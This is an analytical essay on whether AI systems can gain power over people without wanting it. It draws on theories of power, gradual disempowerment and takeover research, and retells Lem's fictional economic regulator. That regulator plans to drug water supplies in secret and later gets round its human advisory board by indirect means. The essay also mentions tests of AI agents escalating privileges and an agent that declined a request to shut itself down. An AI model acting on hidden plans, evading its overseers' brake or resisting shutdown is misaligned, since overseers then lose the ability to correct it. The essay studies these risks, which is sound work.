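# Can AI Gain Influence Without Wanting Power?

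## Two claims about power and desire

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, instead of people, determine what happens in a society. Scientists have discussed the possibility since the middle of the twentieth century. People can come to depend on a thing, and let it determine more and more of their affairs, whether or not it wants them to. A common reply to concerns about a takeover is that machines do not want anything, and so cannot want power. How reassuring this is depends on how far gaining power requires wanting it.

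### The office scheduler

Suppose an insurance office with 120 employees buys a program to write its weekly staff rosters. The program uses holiday requests and past call volumes to propose who works when, and the office manager reads each roster before signing it. The rosters are good, and after some months the manager signs them without reading them. Since wages are most of what the office spends, the directors then let the program also set each department's budget. Two years later, the clerk who used to make the rosters by hand has left, and payroll takes its figures straight from the program. One morning the program fails to start, and nobody knows who should be at work.

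The scheduler has certainly gained influence, meaning the difference a system makes to what people do, believe or get, intended or not. If power over someone is a standing ability to affect that person's options or interests, the scheduler seems to have power too, though some philosophers hold that power requires intention.

The scheduler gained influence without seeking it. Power-seeking is acting in order to gain or keep power, and nothing the scheduler did fits that description. Its influence grew entirely because the manager stopped reading, the directors added the budgets, and nobody replaced the clerk.

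Offices like this one are plausible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists allocating work schedules first among the uses of "algorithmic management" tools, which instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers found adoption of 90% in the United States and an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed. These figures cover all such tools, so they do not show how many firms have handed over anything as important as a budget. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that managers complained of unclear accountability and of tools whose logic they could not easily follow. Managers with these problems will find it hard to check a tool's work.

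In December 2021, criminals disabled part of Kronos, a workforce management service that many hospitals relied on for timekeeping, scheduling and payroll (American Hospital Association, 2021). *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* (Sullivan, 2022), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, said the attack affected about 8 million employees. City workers in Santa Fe filled in spreadsheets. A hospital in Montana repeated an early December paycheck, and more than 250 nurses missed out on pay. Hospitals kept treating patients, so losing the service was disruptive, but their dependence on it was not total. The company behind Kronos no doubt wanted customers, but nobody thinks the software itself wanted people to depend on it.

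### The growth claim and the desire claim

The scheduler illustrates the first of two claims, the growth claim, which is that influence can grow without any desire for it. A single real case is enough to establish this modest version. The version that matters for AI adds that influence can grow so far that people no longer make important decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend this stronger version for whole economies, cultures and states, which they think people could stop steering "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already imagined, in the 1960s, a machine that governs a society without wanting to.

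The desire claim is that only agents with desires can seek power. A desire is a state that moves its holder to bring something about, and accounts differ on whether it requires consciousness, biological needs or only the right behaviour. The blog post *It's not Intelligence* (2016) argues that AIs "need desires, plans, and intentions" to take over, and that there had been no progress towards these. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues similarly in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He holds that a computer only follows instructions, however complex the result, and that behaviour that looks goal-oriented is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

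The two claims are compatible, though they can seem like rivals because the growth claim usually comes from people who worry about AI and the desire claim from people who do not. The desire claim limits who can *seek* power but doesn't address what happens when nobody seeks it. Fortnow comes close to holding both, since the same post names "misplaced trust" among the serious risks of AI. The manager who signs rosters without reading them is an example of such trust.

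Anyone who accepts both claims has to give up a familiar argument, which runs as follows.

1. Only agents with desires can seek power.
2. AI systems have no desires.
3. So AI systems cannot seek power.
4. Only something that seeks power can threaten human control.
5. So AI systems cannot threaten human control.

The desire claim is the argument's first premise, and the reasoning is valid through line 3. The step from line 3 to the conclusion requires another premise, often unstated, that only power-seekers threaten human control. The bolder growth claim contradicts that premise.

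The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun take this step in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a well-known 2019 essay in Scientific American. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they say, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This is a good argument against the fear that an AI will spontaneously want to take over the world, as in films. But Zador and LeCun also conclude that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command", which is a much broader claim. The insurance office lost command of its rosters even though no person or system there had a drive to dominate.

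The argument leaves out what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop overseeing them. In "active" loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates people's loss of control from any gain in control by a machine. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the office lacks control on the morning of the failure, even though the scheduler controls nothing then.

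The claim that AI wants nothing does not settle whether it is a threat, and none of this proves that it is one. A scheduler that the office could replace in a week would not endanger anyone's control, however many rosters it wrote. The worrying cases are those in which people can no longer check the system that affects them, a condition political philosophers call domination. Whether AI produces such cases on a large scale is a question of fact.

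### Four combinations

Desire for influence and growth of influence can each occur without the other, and everyday life offers an example of every combination.

| | Influence grows | Influence does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Desires influence** | an ambitious politician who wins office | a failed usurper |
| **Has no desire for it** | a spreading technical standard | a pocket calculator |

Wanting power does not guarantee getting it. When most people think about power, they picture a politician who wants it, works for it and gets it. But Perkin Warbeck claimed the English throne in the 1490s, found foreign backers, and was hanged in 1499 without winning it.

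A technical standard, such as the dimensions of the shipping container, can grow in influence without having any desires. Once some ports had cranes for the standard box, shipowners had a reason to build ships for it, which gave other ports a reason to buy the cranes. The standard now constrains the design of lorries, warehouses and harbours around the world. The people involved did have desires, and some of them lobbied hard for the dimensions they preferred. Likewise, even if an AI system did not seek its influence, a vendor or a director may have very much wanted the system to have it.

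The pocket calculator changed how people do arithmetic, but its role went no further. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this is because a calculator still needs a person who understands which sum to do and what the answer is for, whereas newer AI systems can increasingly take over that reasoning too. The scheduler was like the calculator at first, when the manager read every roster, and gradually became more like the shipping container without acquiring a desire.

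Influence can grow without desire, but desire, or something that functions like it, may make that growth faster and harder to stop. A politician who wants office will look for openings, work around obstacles and recover from defeats, which a container standard cannot do.

### Models, agents and goals

Whether an AI system belongs in the upper or the lower row depends partly on what sort of system it is. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, for example past call volumes into a forecast for Monday. Developers train most modern models instead of writing them rule by rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training uses examples to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A trained model that only forecasts calls produces a forecast when someone runs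 it and otherwise does nothing.

An AI agent uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an agent more strictly, as something that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. For example, the owners of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna 100,000 dollars, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

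Luna's position has a history much like the scheduler's. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) recounts how Luna's developer, Andon Labs, started with an AI-run vending machine in the office of the AI company Anthropic and moved on to shops and cafés within about a year. The company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says these businesses have no human decision-makers. That is true of their daily running at most, since Andon Labs decided on each expansion and remains the formal employer of the shop's workers.

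"Goal" is the most ambiguous of these words. The essayist Jason Crawford (2023) calls a system goal-seeking if it can take actions towards a target state of the world, and a thermostat qualifies. This is a functional goal, an outcome that a system reliably adjusts its behaviour to reach, regardless of what, if anything, it feels. People disagree about whether having a functional goal amounts to having a desire, and the desire claim looks much stronger to those who think it does not. Even if functional goals do count as desires, a system that has one need not have influence as its goal. The scheduler may reshuffle shifts whenever demand changes to keep overtime costs low, without steering towards a larger role in the office.

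One can want power in two ways. Some politicians want it for its own sake, as a final goal, because they enjoy being obeyed. Others want it instrumentally, as a means, because they need a majority to build a hospital. Money is the usual example of a means that is useful to almost anyone. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system whose only final goal is to prove theorems, and point out that it could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. The instrumental convergence thesis is the more general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival.

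This leaves a second gap in Zador and LeCun's argument. The absence of an evolved instinct is a reason to doubt that AI systems will want power for its own sake, but not that power could be useful to a capable agent for other goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains power-seeking as a preference for keeping options open rather than a wish to dominate people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the question of whether AI will hate humanity as a distraction from the mechanisms that could cause harm, but adds that not every capable AI must seek power.

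### Different warning signs, different remedies

Someone who fears power-seeking will examine the AI system. *SysAdmin* (2026) tests AI models by having them act as a system administrator who should have only the access the job requires, then checking for signs such as raising their own privileges without authorisation. The natural remedies also apply to the system: better training, tighter permissions and a reliable way to switch it off.

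Research has concentrated on this side. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could enable a power-seeking system to escape control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated loss of control by this route "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. They also deliberately excluded loss of control through delegation. The insurance office would be just as helpless without its scheduler even if the scheduler showed none of the eight properties.

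To detect influence that nobody sought, one would look at the office and ask how often the manager changes a roster, whether anyone could still draw one up by hand, and how many days the firm could run with the program switched off. Kulveit and colleagues call for this kind of measurement across a whole society and for efforts to protect human influence. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

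It can be hard to tell which side a single incident belongs on. Lichtenberg reports that when journalists at *Fortune* tried out Vendo, another of Andon Labs's agents, one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Vendo refused, and Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct. But Vendo had also refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter claiming the backing of senior staff. An agent that simply rejects unusual instructions from people without authority would have done the same.

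The remedies can also conflict. Making a system more reliable and obedient reduces the danger that it will seek power, but also gives people less reason to check it. In the insurance office, the manager stopped reading the rosters because they were good.

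## Which kinds of power require an intention

The office scheduler made a large difference to people's working weeks, so it had influence. Whether it also had power over them depends on how power is defined, which social scientists have argued about for about a century. Some say the holder of power must intend something. Others require only a preference, an interest, or the ability to have acted differently. A machine can more easily meet a definition that assumes less about the holder's mind.

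Four cases help compare the definitions. A thermostat keeps an office at 20 degrees. A market sets the price of bread, although nobody in it chooses that price. A recommender system, the software behind a video site's suggestions, picks each viewer's next video to increase viewing time. A benevolent master owns a slave but lets him do as he likes. The master could interfere at any moment but never does, so his case shows the difference between having power and using it.

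### Getting one's way

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). In 1938, the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. Something without a will or intentions has no power by either definition. The thermostat and the market therefore have none, and the recommender is at most an instrument of the company that runs it. The benevolent master has power in Weber's sense, because he would get his way if he and the slave disagreed. Russell's definition fits him less well, because he produces few effects while he leaves the slave alone.

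These definitions capture what people usually mean when they call a politician powerful. But *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes investors whose decisions put people out of work, though the investors have never heard of these people and intend nothing for them. If power extends only to intended effects, an investor could reduce their power by not finding out what happens to the workers.

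The American political scientist Jack Nagel replaced intentions with preferences. In 1975 he defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. On this definition, an actor can have power without doing anything. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that, without being ordered to and without telling him, they kill a troublesome police officer because he would have wanted it.

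Whether the recommender has power in Nagel's sense depends on what counts as a preference. Its functional goal is to increase viewing time, and this goal causes people to watch more. If a functional goal counts as a preference, the recommender has power, and so does a thermostat that makes people take off their jumpers. Neither has power if a preference must involve feeling or caring.

### Systematic luck

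Some people regularly get what they want without being powerful. The British political philosopher Brian Barry defined "luck" as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose a farmers' association has a 70% chance of a subsidy if it stays silent and 75% if it lobbies. Its luck is 0.70 and its decisiveness is 0.05. A rival association facing a hostile minister might raise its chances from 10% to 50% by lobbying. It gets its way less often, but its decisiveness is 0.40. Barry ties power to the range of unfavourable situations in which an actor is decisive, so the rival may well be more powerful.

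The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. Groups with "systematic luck" regularly get what they want without acting, because of how their society works. In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, Dowding argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky in this way. Capitalists, for example, benefit even when they ask for nothing, because governments that want to be re-elected avoid measures that would deter investment. Dowding
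 distinguishes powerful groups from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains very little here. They argue that an advantage lasting for generations, unlike a lottery win, must have causes, and they find those causes in political choices. Scandinavian countries, for example, distribute income very differently from other capitalist countries. Abizadeh also thinks that people can have power without acting, and calls this "elicitory" power. It still requires an attitude, since the power-holder must welcome the outcome, or the outcome must be one that would come about if he favoured it.

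Systematic luck means getting what one wants without trying, so the office scheduler, which wants nothing, cannot have it, even though its role grew without any effort on its part. Its vendor can, because each manager who stops checking the rosters makes the next contract renewal safer, even if the vendor never asked for that. Dowding's test is still informative about the scheduler. If the directors took the budgets away from it, a program that only fills in rosters would not respond.

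### Power without a plan

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". This definition does not require intention. Taken literally, it gives a recommender system power over a viewer who stays up until two in the morning watching its suggestions, and it gives the price of bread power over a family that switches to rice. Dahl had people and organisations in mind, and the literal reading is too broad, since it would also give a rainstorm power over people who open umbrellas.

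In 1974 the British political theorist Steven Lukes held that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. He defined power by interests rather than wants because power can shape what people want. A recommender that gradually gave its viewers a taste for what it offered would never meet resistance, so Weber's definition would not cover its influence. But Lukes's 1974 definition does not easily account for the benevolent master, who has power but harms nobody. Lukes later saw power as a capacity that its holder may never use.

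Lukes and Haglund argue that power need not be intentional, involve a positive act or satisfy the holder's wants. One of their examples is a judge, whose wishes are supposed to be irrelevant to the sentence. The judge's power comes from rules that other people accept. This is probably the easiest kind of power to imagine a machine having, since a court could adopt a rule that gave a program's output the force of a sentence. Lukes and Haglund do not go that far. In their account, a power-holder is still someone who could have acted otherwise and who might bear responsibility. They also hold that power usually serves the holder's interests, and a recommender has no obvious interests.

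The French philosopher Michel Foucault is the most likely to accept that power can arise without anyone planning it. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he described power relations as intentional but "nonsubjective", meaning that people pursue aims at every point but nobody chooses the overall pattern. The insurance office fits this description well. The manager wanted to save time, the directors wanted to control the wage bill, and together they produced an arrangement that neither had planned. Markets fit too. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) applies a similar idea to online services. Bidders on eBay establish prices, and YouTube's viewers generate information about videos, without needing to know that they are doing so.

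However, the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Foucault as saying that talk of mechanisms of power supposes that "certain persons exercise power over others". In his account, the people involved have many intentions, but no single person's intentions explain the result.

### Domination and the need for an agent

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit uses the example of a slave with a benevolent master to argue that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. One party dominates another, in his account, to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the interfering party need not take any notice of the other's interests or opinions. The slave may do as he likes today, but only because the master allows it, so the slave has good reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. However kind the master is,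 the slave is not free unless he has some way to check the master's power.

Domination therefore requires no intention to interfere, though in Pettit's version it does require someone capable of forming such an intention. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) illustrates this with a passenger on the Metro who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat. He gets in her way by accident, and Pettit counts only more or less intentional interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Pettit and his followers restrict domination to agents who can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires.

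It seems to follow that software cannot dominate anyone, and Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw that conclusion in *Rule by Automation*. They compare automated systems with officials who have discretion, such as police officers allowed to search anyone they reasonably suspect. A citizen is at the mercy of the officer's judgement but has no need to be polite to a red-light camera. Automating the law could therefore make people freer. One objection is that the camera enforces the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for some systems, including a bank's loan algorithm that customers cannot contest. They think automation reduces domination only under certain conditions, for example if citizens' representatives introduce the system and citizens can challenge its decisions.

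Other philosophers deny that domination needs a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in the park of a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but the law would punish him effectively only for attacking a man. She argues that only the women are dominated, because of their unequal standing, whether or not a mugger ever turns up. On this view, laws and customs can dominate people. William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as making a related claim, that markets dominate producers by forcing them to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a newer example from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, of warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of slow workers, who typically cannot contest this.

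Pettit's side replies that structures only make domination possible, and that people do the dominating. They have good reason to insist on this, because if anything that narrows someone's choices can dominate, then bad weather can, and domination is no longer an injustice that anyone could complain about. But unlike the weather, algorithms and laws are made by people, who could change them. A warehouse worker who has lost a shift can also ask two separate questions: who is to blame, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Pettit's restriction to agents helps only with the first.

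The disagreement about AI arises partly because people have different systems in mind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition to a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost everything. He argues that even if it were kind, people would live like the pets of a kind owner, because it could harm them if it wanted to. That reason applies only to a machine that can want things. Sparrow admits that a machine guaranteed never to want to harm anyone would push intuitions about liberty to their limits, though he thinks it would still dominate people. Sparks and Jayaram discuss systems with nothing like a will, so they can deny that a loan program dominates its applicants without disagreeing with Sparrow.

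Hamilton discusses social media and advertising algorithms already in use. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour before anything has interfered with him, much as the slave does. Hamilton says that both the algorithms and the companies behind them dominate people. The example better supports the claim about companies, since they decide what to track and could stop.

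### Lazar's automatic authorities

The philosopher Seth Lazar allows that an AI system can itself hold power. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by substantially determining what those others may know and have, and what their options will be. A system can affect someone's interests directly, as when it allocates housing. It can change the person's options, as when a contract automatically disables a leased car after a missed payment. It can also shape beliefs and desires, as a search engine does by ranking one page above another.

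Lazar measures such power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Small effects can add up. A system that shifted each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent would have little power over any of them but could decide the election.

Often the system is only a tool. A program that applies rules written in advance gives power to whoever wrote them. Lazar thinks the system itself very likely has power if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. This is most plausible for systems that learned their behaviour and operate too fast, or on too large a scale, for their operators to control. He stresses that this sort of agency requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility.

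It is unclear what "could do otherwise" means for a machine. A thermostat would have done otherwise if the room had been colder, but presumably that is not enough. Lazar also considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. This seems hasty, because their developers retrain them, restrict them and withdraw them from sale. Lazar himself observes that OpenAI governs its users through what its models refuse to do, which suggests that at least some of ChatGPT's power is OpenAI's.

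Markets have no power in Lazar's account. He uses the word only for relations between agents, arguing that other concepts can describe how social structures affect people's prospects.

### A measure that needs no intention

Computer scientists have proposed a way to measure power that avoids questions about minds. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, ask how much the operator of an algorithm could change people by changing the algorithm. A prediction is performative if it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can alter the traffic. The performative power of an operator is

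$$P = \sup_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(x_i, x_i^{g})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who use the service. The data about person $i$ under the present algorithm is $x_i$, for example how many minutes of political videos the person watches a day. If the operator switched to algorithm $g$, the data would be $x_i^{g}$. The distance between the two is $d$, which for minutes is simply the size of the difference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. To find $P$, one works out the average change for every algorithm in $G$, the set of those the operator could deploy, and takes the largest. ("Sup", for supremum, also covers cases in which the averages approach a limit without reaching it.)

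Suppose a video site has four viewers. Its operator could switch to algorithm A, which promotes political videos to everyone, or to algorithm B, which promotes them only to people who already watch a lot.

| Viewer | Minutes now | With A | Change | With B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 20 | 26 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Chloe | 30 | 33 | 3 | 38 | 8 |
| Dev | 40 | 43 | 3 | 50 | 10 |
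| **Average** | 25 | 29 | 4 | 25 | 9 |

The average change is 4 minutes with A and 9 with B, so the operator's performative power is 9 minutes a day. Algorithm B leaves average viewing unchanged at 25 minutes, so the site's totals alone would not show its effect.

An investigator can calculate all this without knowing what the company is trying to achieve, or whether it succeeds. Hardt and colleagues also point out that the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on $P$, because $P$ is the largest effect available. Measuring only algorithm A would show that the company's power was at least 4 minutes. Its power is 9 minutes even if it never uses B, much as the benevolent master has power that he never uses.

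In their theoretical model, a monopoly can have a lot of performative power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Competition reduces it, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, since users of either can leave. Hardt and colleagues also show that a firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from people's existing behaviour. A firm with a lot of it can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. A company that tests different versions of its algorithm and keeps whichever performs best may end up steering its users without anyone deciding to.

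The measure records how much people change, but not whether the change is bad for them or whether they could contest it. It also depends on someone choosing which data to look at. And because it scores one operator at a time, it could miss the influence of a whole industry. If ten sites ran similar recommenders, each might score close to zero because its users could get the same thing elsewhere, even though together the ten shaped what everyone watched.

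### The four cases compared

Applied to the four cases, the definitions give the following answers.

| | Thermostat | Market | Recommender system | Benevolent master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weber** | no | no | no, but its operator may | yes |
| **Russell** | no | no | no, but its operator may | only when he acts |
| **Nagel** | if a functional goal is a preference | no | if a functional goal is a preference | yes |
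| **Dahl, read literally** | a little | yes | yes | yes |
| **Lukes, later view** | no | no, but investors do | no, but its operator may | yes |
| **Foucault** | no | a pattern nobody chose | part of such a pattern | yes |
| **Pettit (domination)** | no | no | no, but its operator may | yes |
| **Lazar** | no | no | if nobody effectively controls it | yes |
| **Performative power** | slight, for whoever sets it | undefined, as it has no operator | belongs to its operator | large |

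The master has power under nearly every definition in the table. The recommender has it without qualification only under Dahl's, and under most of the others the power belongs to the company that runs the recommender.

### Whether the power belongs to the owners

A sceptic could conclude that machines never have power and that talk of powerful AI distracts from the people who own it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried about people who would use machines to rule over others. The sceptic seems right about many current systems. Lazar notes that when Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg has a feed algorithm changed, it affects millions of people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps could work on nearly all smartphones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks public health authorities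 should have made that decision.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems are centres of power in their own right, comparable to states and companies. They say this claim is about how the systems function and does not depend on whether the systems are conscious, and they point out that AI already screens job applicants and decides on loans with little human involvement. The comparison with companies is fair, since few people would say that a large company's power is simply its shareholders' power. But a bank may still control its lending even if people are little involved in each loan, because its directors may be able to change the criteria in an afternoon.

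Lazar's condition of effective control is more useful here, because someone can own a system without fully controlling it. The directors of the insurance office could have deleted the scheduler at any time. After the clerk left, however, deleting it would have meant a week without rosters or pay, so they were unlikely to do it. They still had some control over the scheduler, but less than before the clerk left, even though their legal rights had not changed.

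If the machine has no power, its owners may not have it either. Lazar begins by quoting the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". Chin and colleagues allow for the same possibility when they distinguish people losing control from a machine gaining it.

Where the objection succeeds, it helps in deciding whom to regulate or sue, but it does little to help a person whose loan application a bank has refused. If she cannot contest the decision, the bank dominates her even though its software wants nothing.

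### When AI's gain is a human loss

An AI system could also gain power without anyone losing it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that writers on AI takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize power, and have neglected whether this would disempower humans. By power he means roughly anything, such as money or technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. He then distinguishes three losses that people might suffer.

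For Bales, domination is illegitimate power over someone. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the team but does not disempower it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. His notion is therefore close to Pettit's, and it implies that a scheduler may be no more sinister than the coach if staff can successfully appeal against the rosters.

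Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, such as by getting food and shelter and forming relationships. AI can gain power without incapacitating people. An AI system that grew rich by inventing medicines could leave people better able to live as they wish. But if it used its wealth to buy up land or energy that people needed, they would lose access to those resources.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The conflict between AI systems and people is much more direct here, because they cannot both play the main part in deciding how society develops. Disenfranchised people could still be comfortable, like a slave with a benevolent master.

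Bales concludes that AI empowerment could lead to human disempowerment in several ways, but that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. However, his paper is about systems that actively seize power. He mentions but sets aside another route, in which people use AI in so many areas that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or meaningfully shape.

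## Lem's regulator, which governs without wanting to

Stanisław Lem worked through the kind of case that Bales leaves aside, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer follow what is happening to them. In *Summa Technologiae*, a book about the future of technology published in 1964 and in English in 2013, he imagines a machine that runs a country's economy. The machine has no ambition and doesn't lie, but it ends up changing people's bodies without their consent.

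Lem had little patience with stories about robots that rebel. He thought that every young science produces myths, and that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had revived the medieval myth of the homunculus, or artificial man. People argued about whether anyone could build a copy of the human brain. Lem thought it was possible but that nobody would bother, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold but don't. He dismissed the revolt of the machines as an even older myth, with a computer in the role of the devil. Both myths are based on the assumption that machines will think like people. Lem expected dangers too, but completely different ones from those in the myths.

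### A machine that nobody understands

Lem's machine is a "black box", a device that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. He observes that no single person understands all the tools of a modern society, but society as a whole does, because one engineer understands lifts and another understands televisions. Nobody would understand Lem's black boxes, not even their builders, and nobody would need to as long as the right outputs followed from the inputs. He thinks such machines are possible because people already rely on one when they move. A man can jump over a ditch without being able to write the equations that describe his jump.

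In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) credits Lem with anticipating modern AI. Lem expected intelligent machines to come from something like evolution rather than a designer's plan, and he saw promise in perceptrons, early networks of artificial neurons that learned from examples. Comparing the machines Lem expected to modern AI is fair as far as opacity goes, since nobody can fully explain what a modern model's weights do.

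### The steel mill

Lem starts with a single factory, a steel mill that the British management theorist Stafford Beer proposed to give a "brain" modelled on a living organism. If coal arrived late or demand fell, the mill would reorganise itself until it was back in balance. It would be a regulator, a device or institution that responds to disturbances to keep some quantity within set limits. Some experts complained that Beer's design lacked "religion". An organism will do anything to survive, including killing other organisms, and they wondered what would stop the mill from destroying its competitors. It was also unclear whether the mill should maximise production or profit, and whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stopped needing steel.

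Beer proposed putting a board of owners above the brain to make the general decisions. Lem thinks this changes little, because the brain will still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever efficiency requires it, and those are moral decisions even if nobody on the board makes them. The mill no longer regulates itself if the brain has to consult a manager before every such step, but a brain that acts alone will affect people's lives in ways its builders never foresaw. One mill could bring down a national economy by doing its job so well that it bankrupts all the others.

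Rules offer only limited protection. Lem supposes that every mill's program includes laws to protect workers. The mills then treat their workers better, but they may do more harm to competitors or to steel producers abroad. A box that took everybody's interests into account would be a different, less efficient machine, so a firm with competitors would be reluctant to buy it.

### The ruling machine and its brake

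One remedy is to put a higher black box in charge of the others, to enforce labour law and fair dealing between firms and to maintain full employment. At first it governs only machines. Lem points out that nobody could give it complete knowledge of the economy when building it, so it would have to learn from its mistakes, and a country might go through several terrible crises while the regulator learned. Even if it came to know far more than all economists combined, it would still act on partial knowledge.

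Suppose the higher box has brought the economy into balance, with a high standard of living. Its forecasts then show that the population is growing too fast for this standard to last. It also receives a report on a chemical that is harmless to health but leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. The box selects a plan to add small doses to the drinking water. The plan will work only if it is secret, since many people would otherwise drink from wells and rivers. Lem calls this tendency toward hidden rule "cryptocracy".

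Lem supposes that the designers have prepared for this by programming the box to publish every change before making it, so that a human advisory board can block it. The board reads about the drug and stops it.

Lem accepts that the brake works here, but doubts that it would work in general. Few plans are as obviously unacceptable as a drug in the water, so the board usually won't know whether to stop them. If it stops too many, the box no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests the board would represent. Lem suggests that in the America of the early 1960s it would have blocked free health care, just as Congress had blocked President Kennedy.

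He then warns against underestimating the box. If the board halts it two or three times, it will probably develop a new strategy, such as encouraging people to marry later or giving small families an economic advantage. If that fails too, it will try something more roundabout.

Lem's example is a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation, which is harmless by itself. A different medicine, which men take for baldness, has caused a second mutation, and the two together reduce fertility. The box has no information about the mutations or their effect. It searches millions of social statistics for correlations, finds that population growth is lower where people use the tooth medicine, and reports this to the board, as its program requires. The board's scientists test the tooth medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness medicine, and conclude that it has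 no effect on fertility. The board therefore sees no reason to apply the brake. The box promotes the tooth medicine, and some generations later fewer children are born.

Lem says that after a hundred years a side effect of prosperity might turn out to be a short tail on every sixth child, even though nobody in this story has deceived anyone. He also says that no list of rules written in advance could exclude every such outcome.

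The example is weaker than it looks, however, because the board had the one fact it needed, the correlation, and discarded it after a poor test. Comparing the birth rates of couples who took one medicine, both or neither would have caught this case, so Lem's conclusion depends on there being too many cases to study properly. If the box proposed 1,000 measures a year and the board could investigate only 50 properly, the board would have to guess about the other 950. Such a backlog is plausible for a machine that searches millions of statistics, but Lem assumes it without arguing for it.

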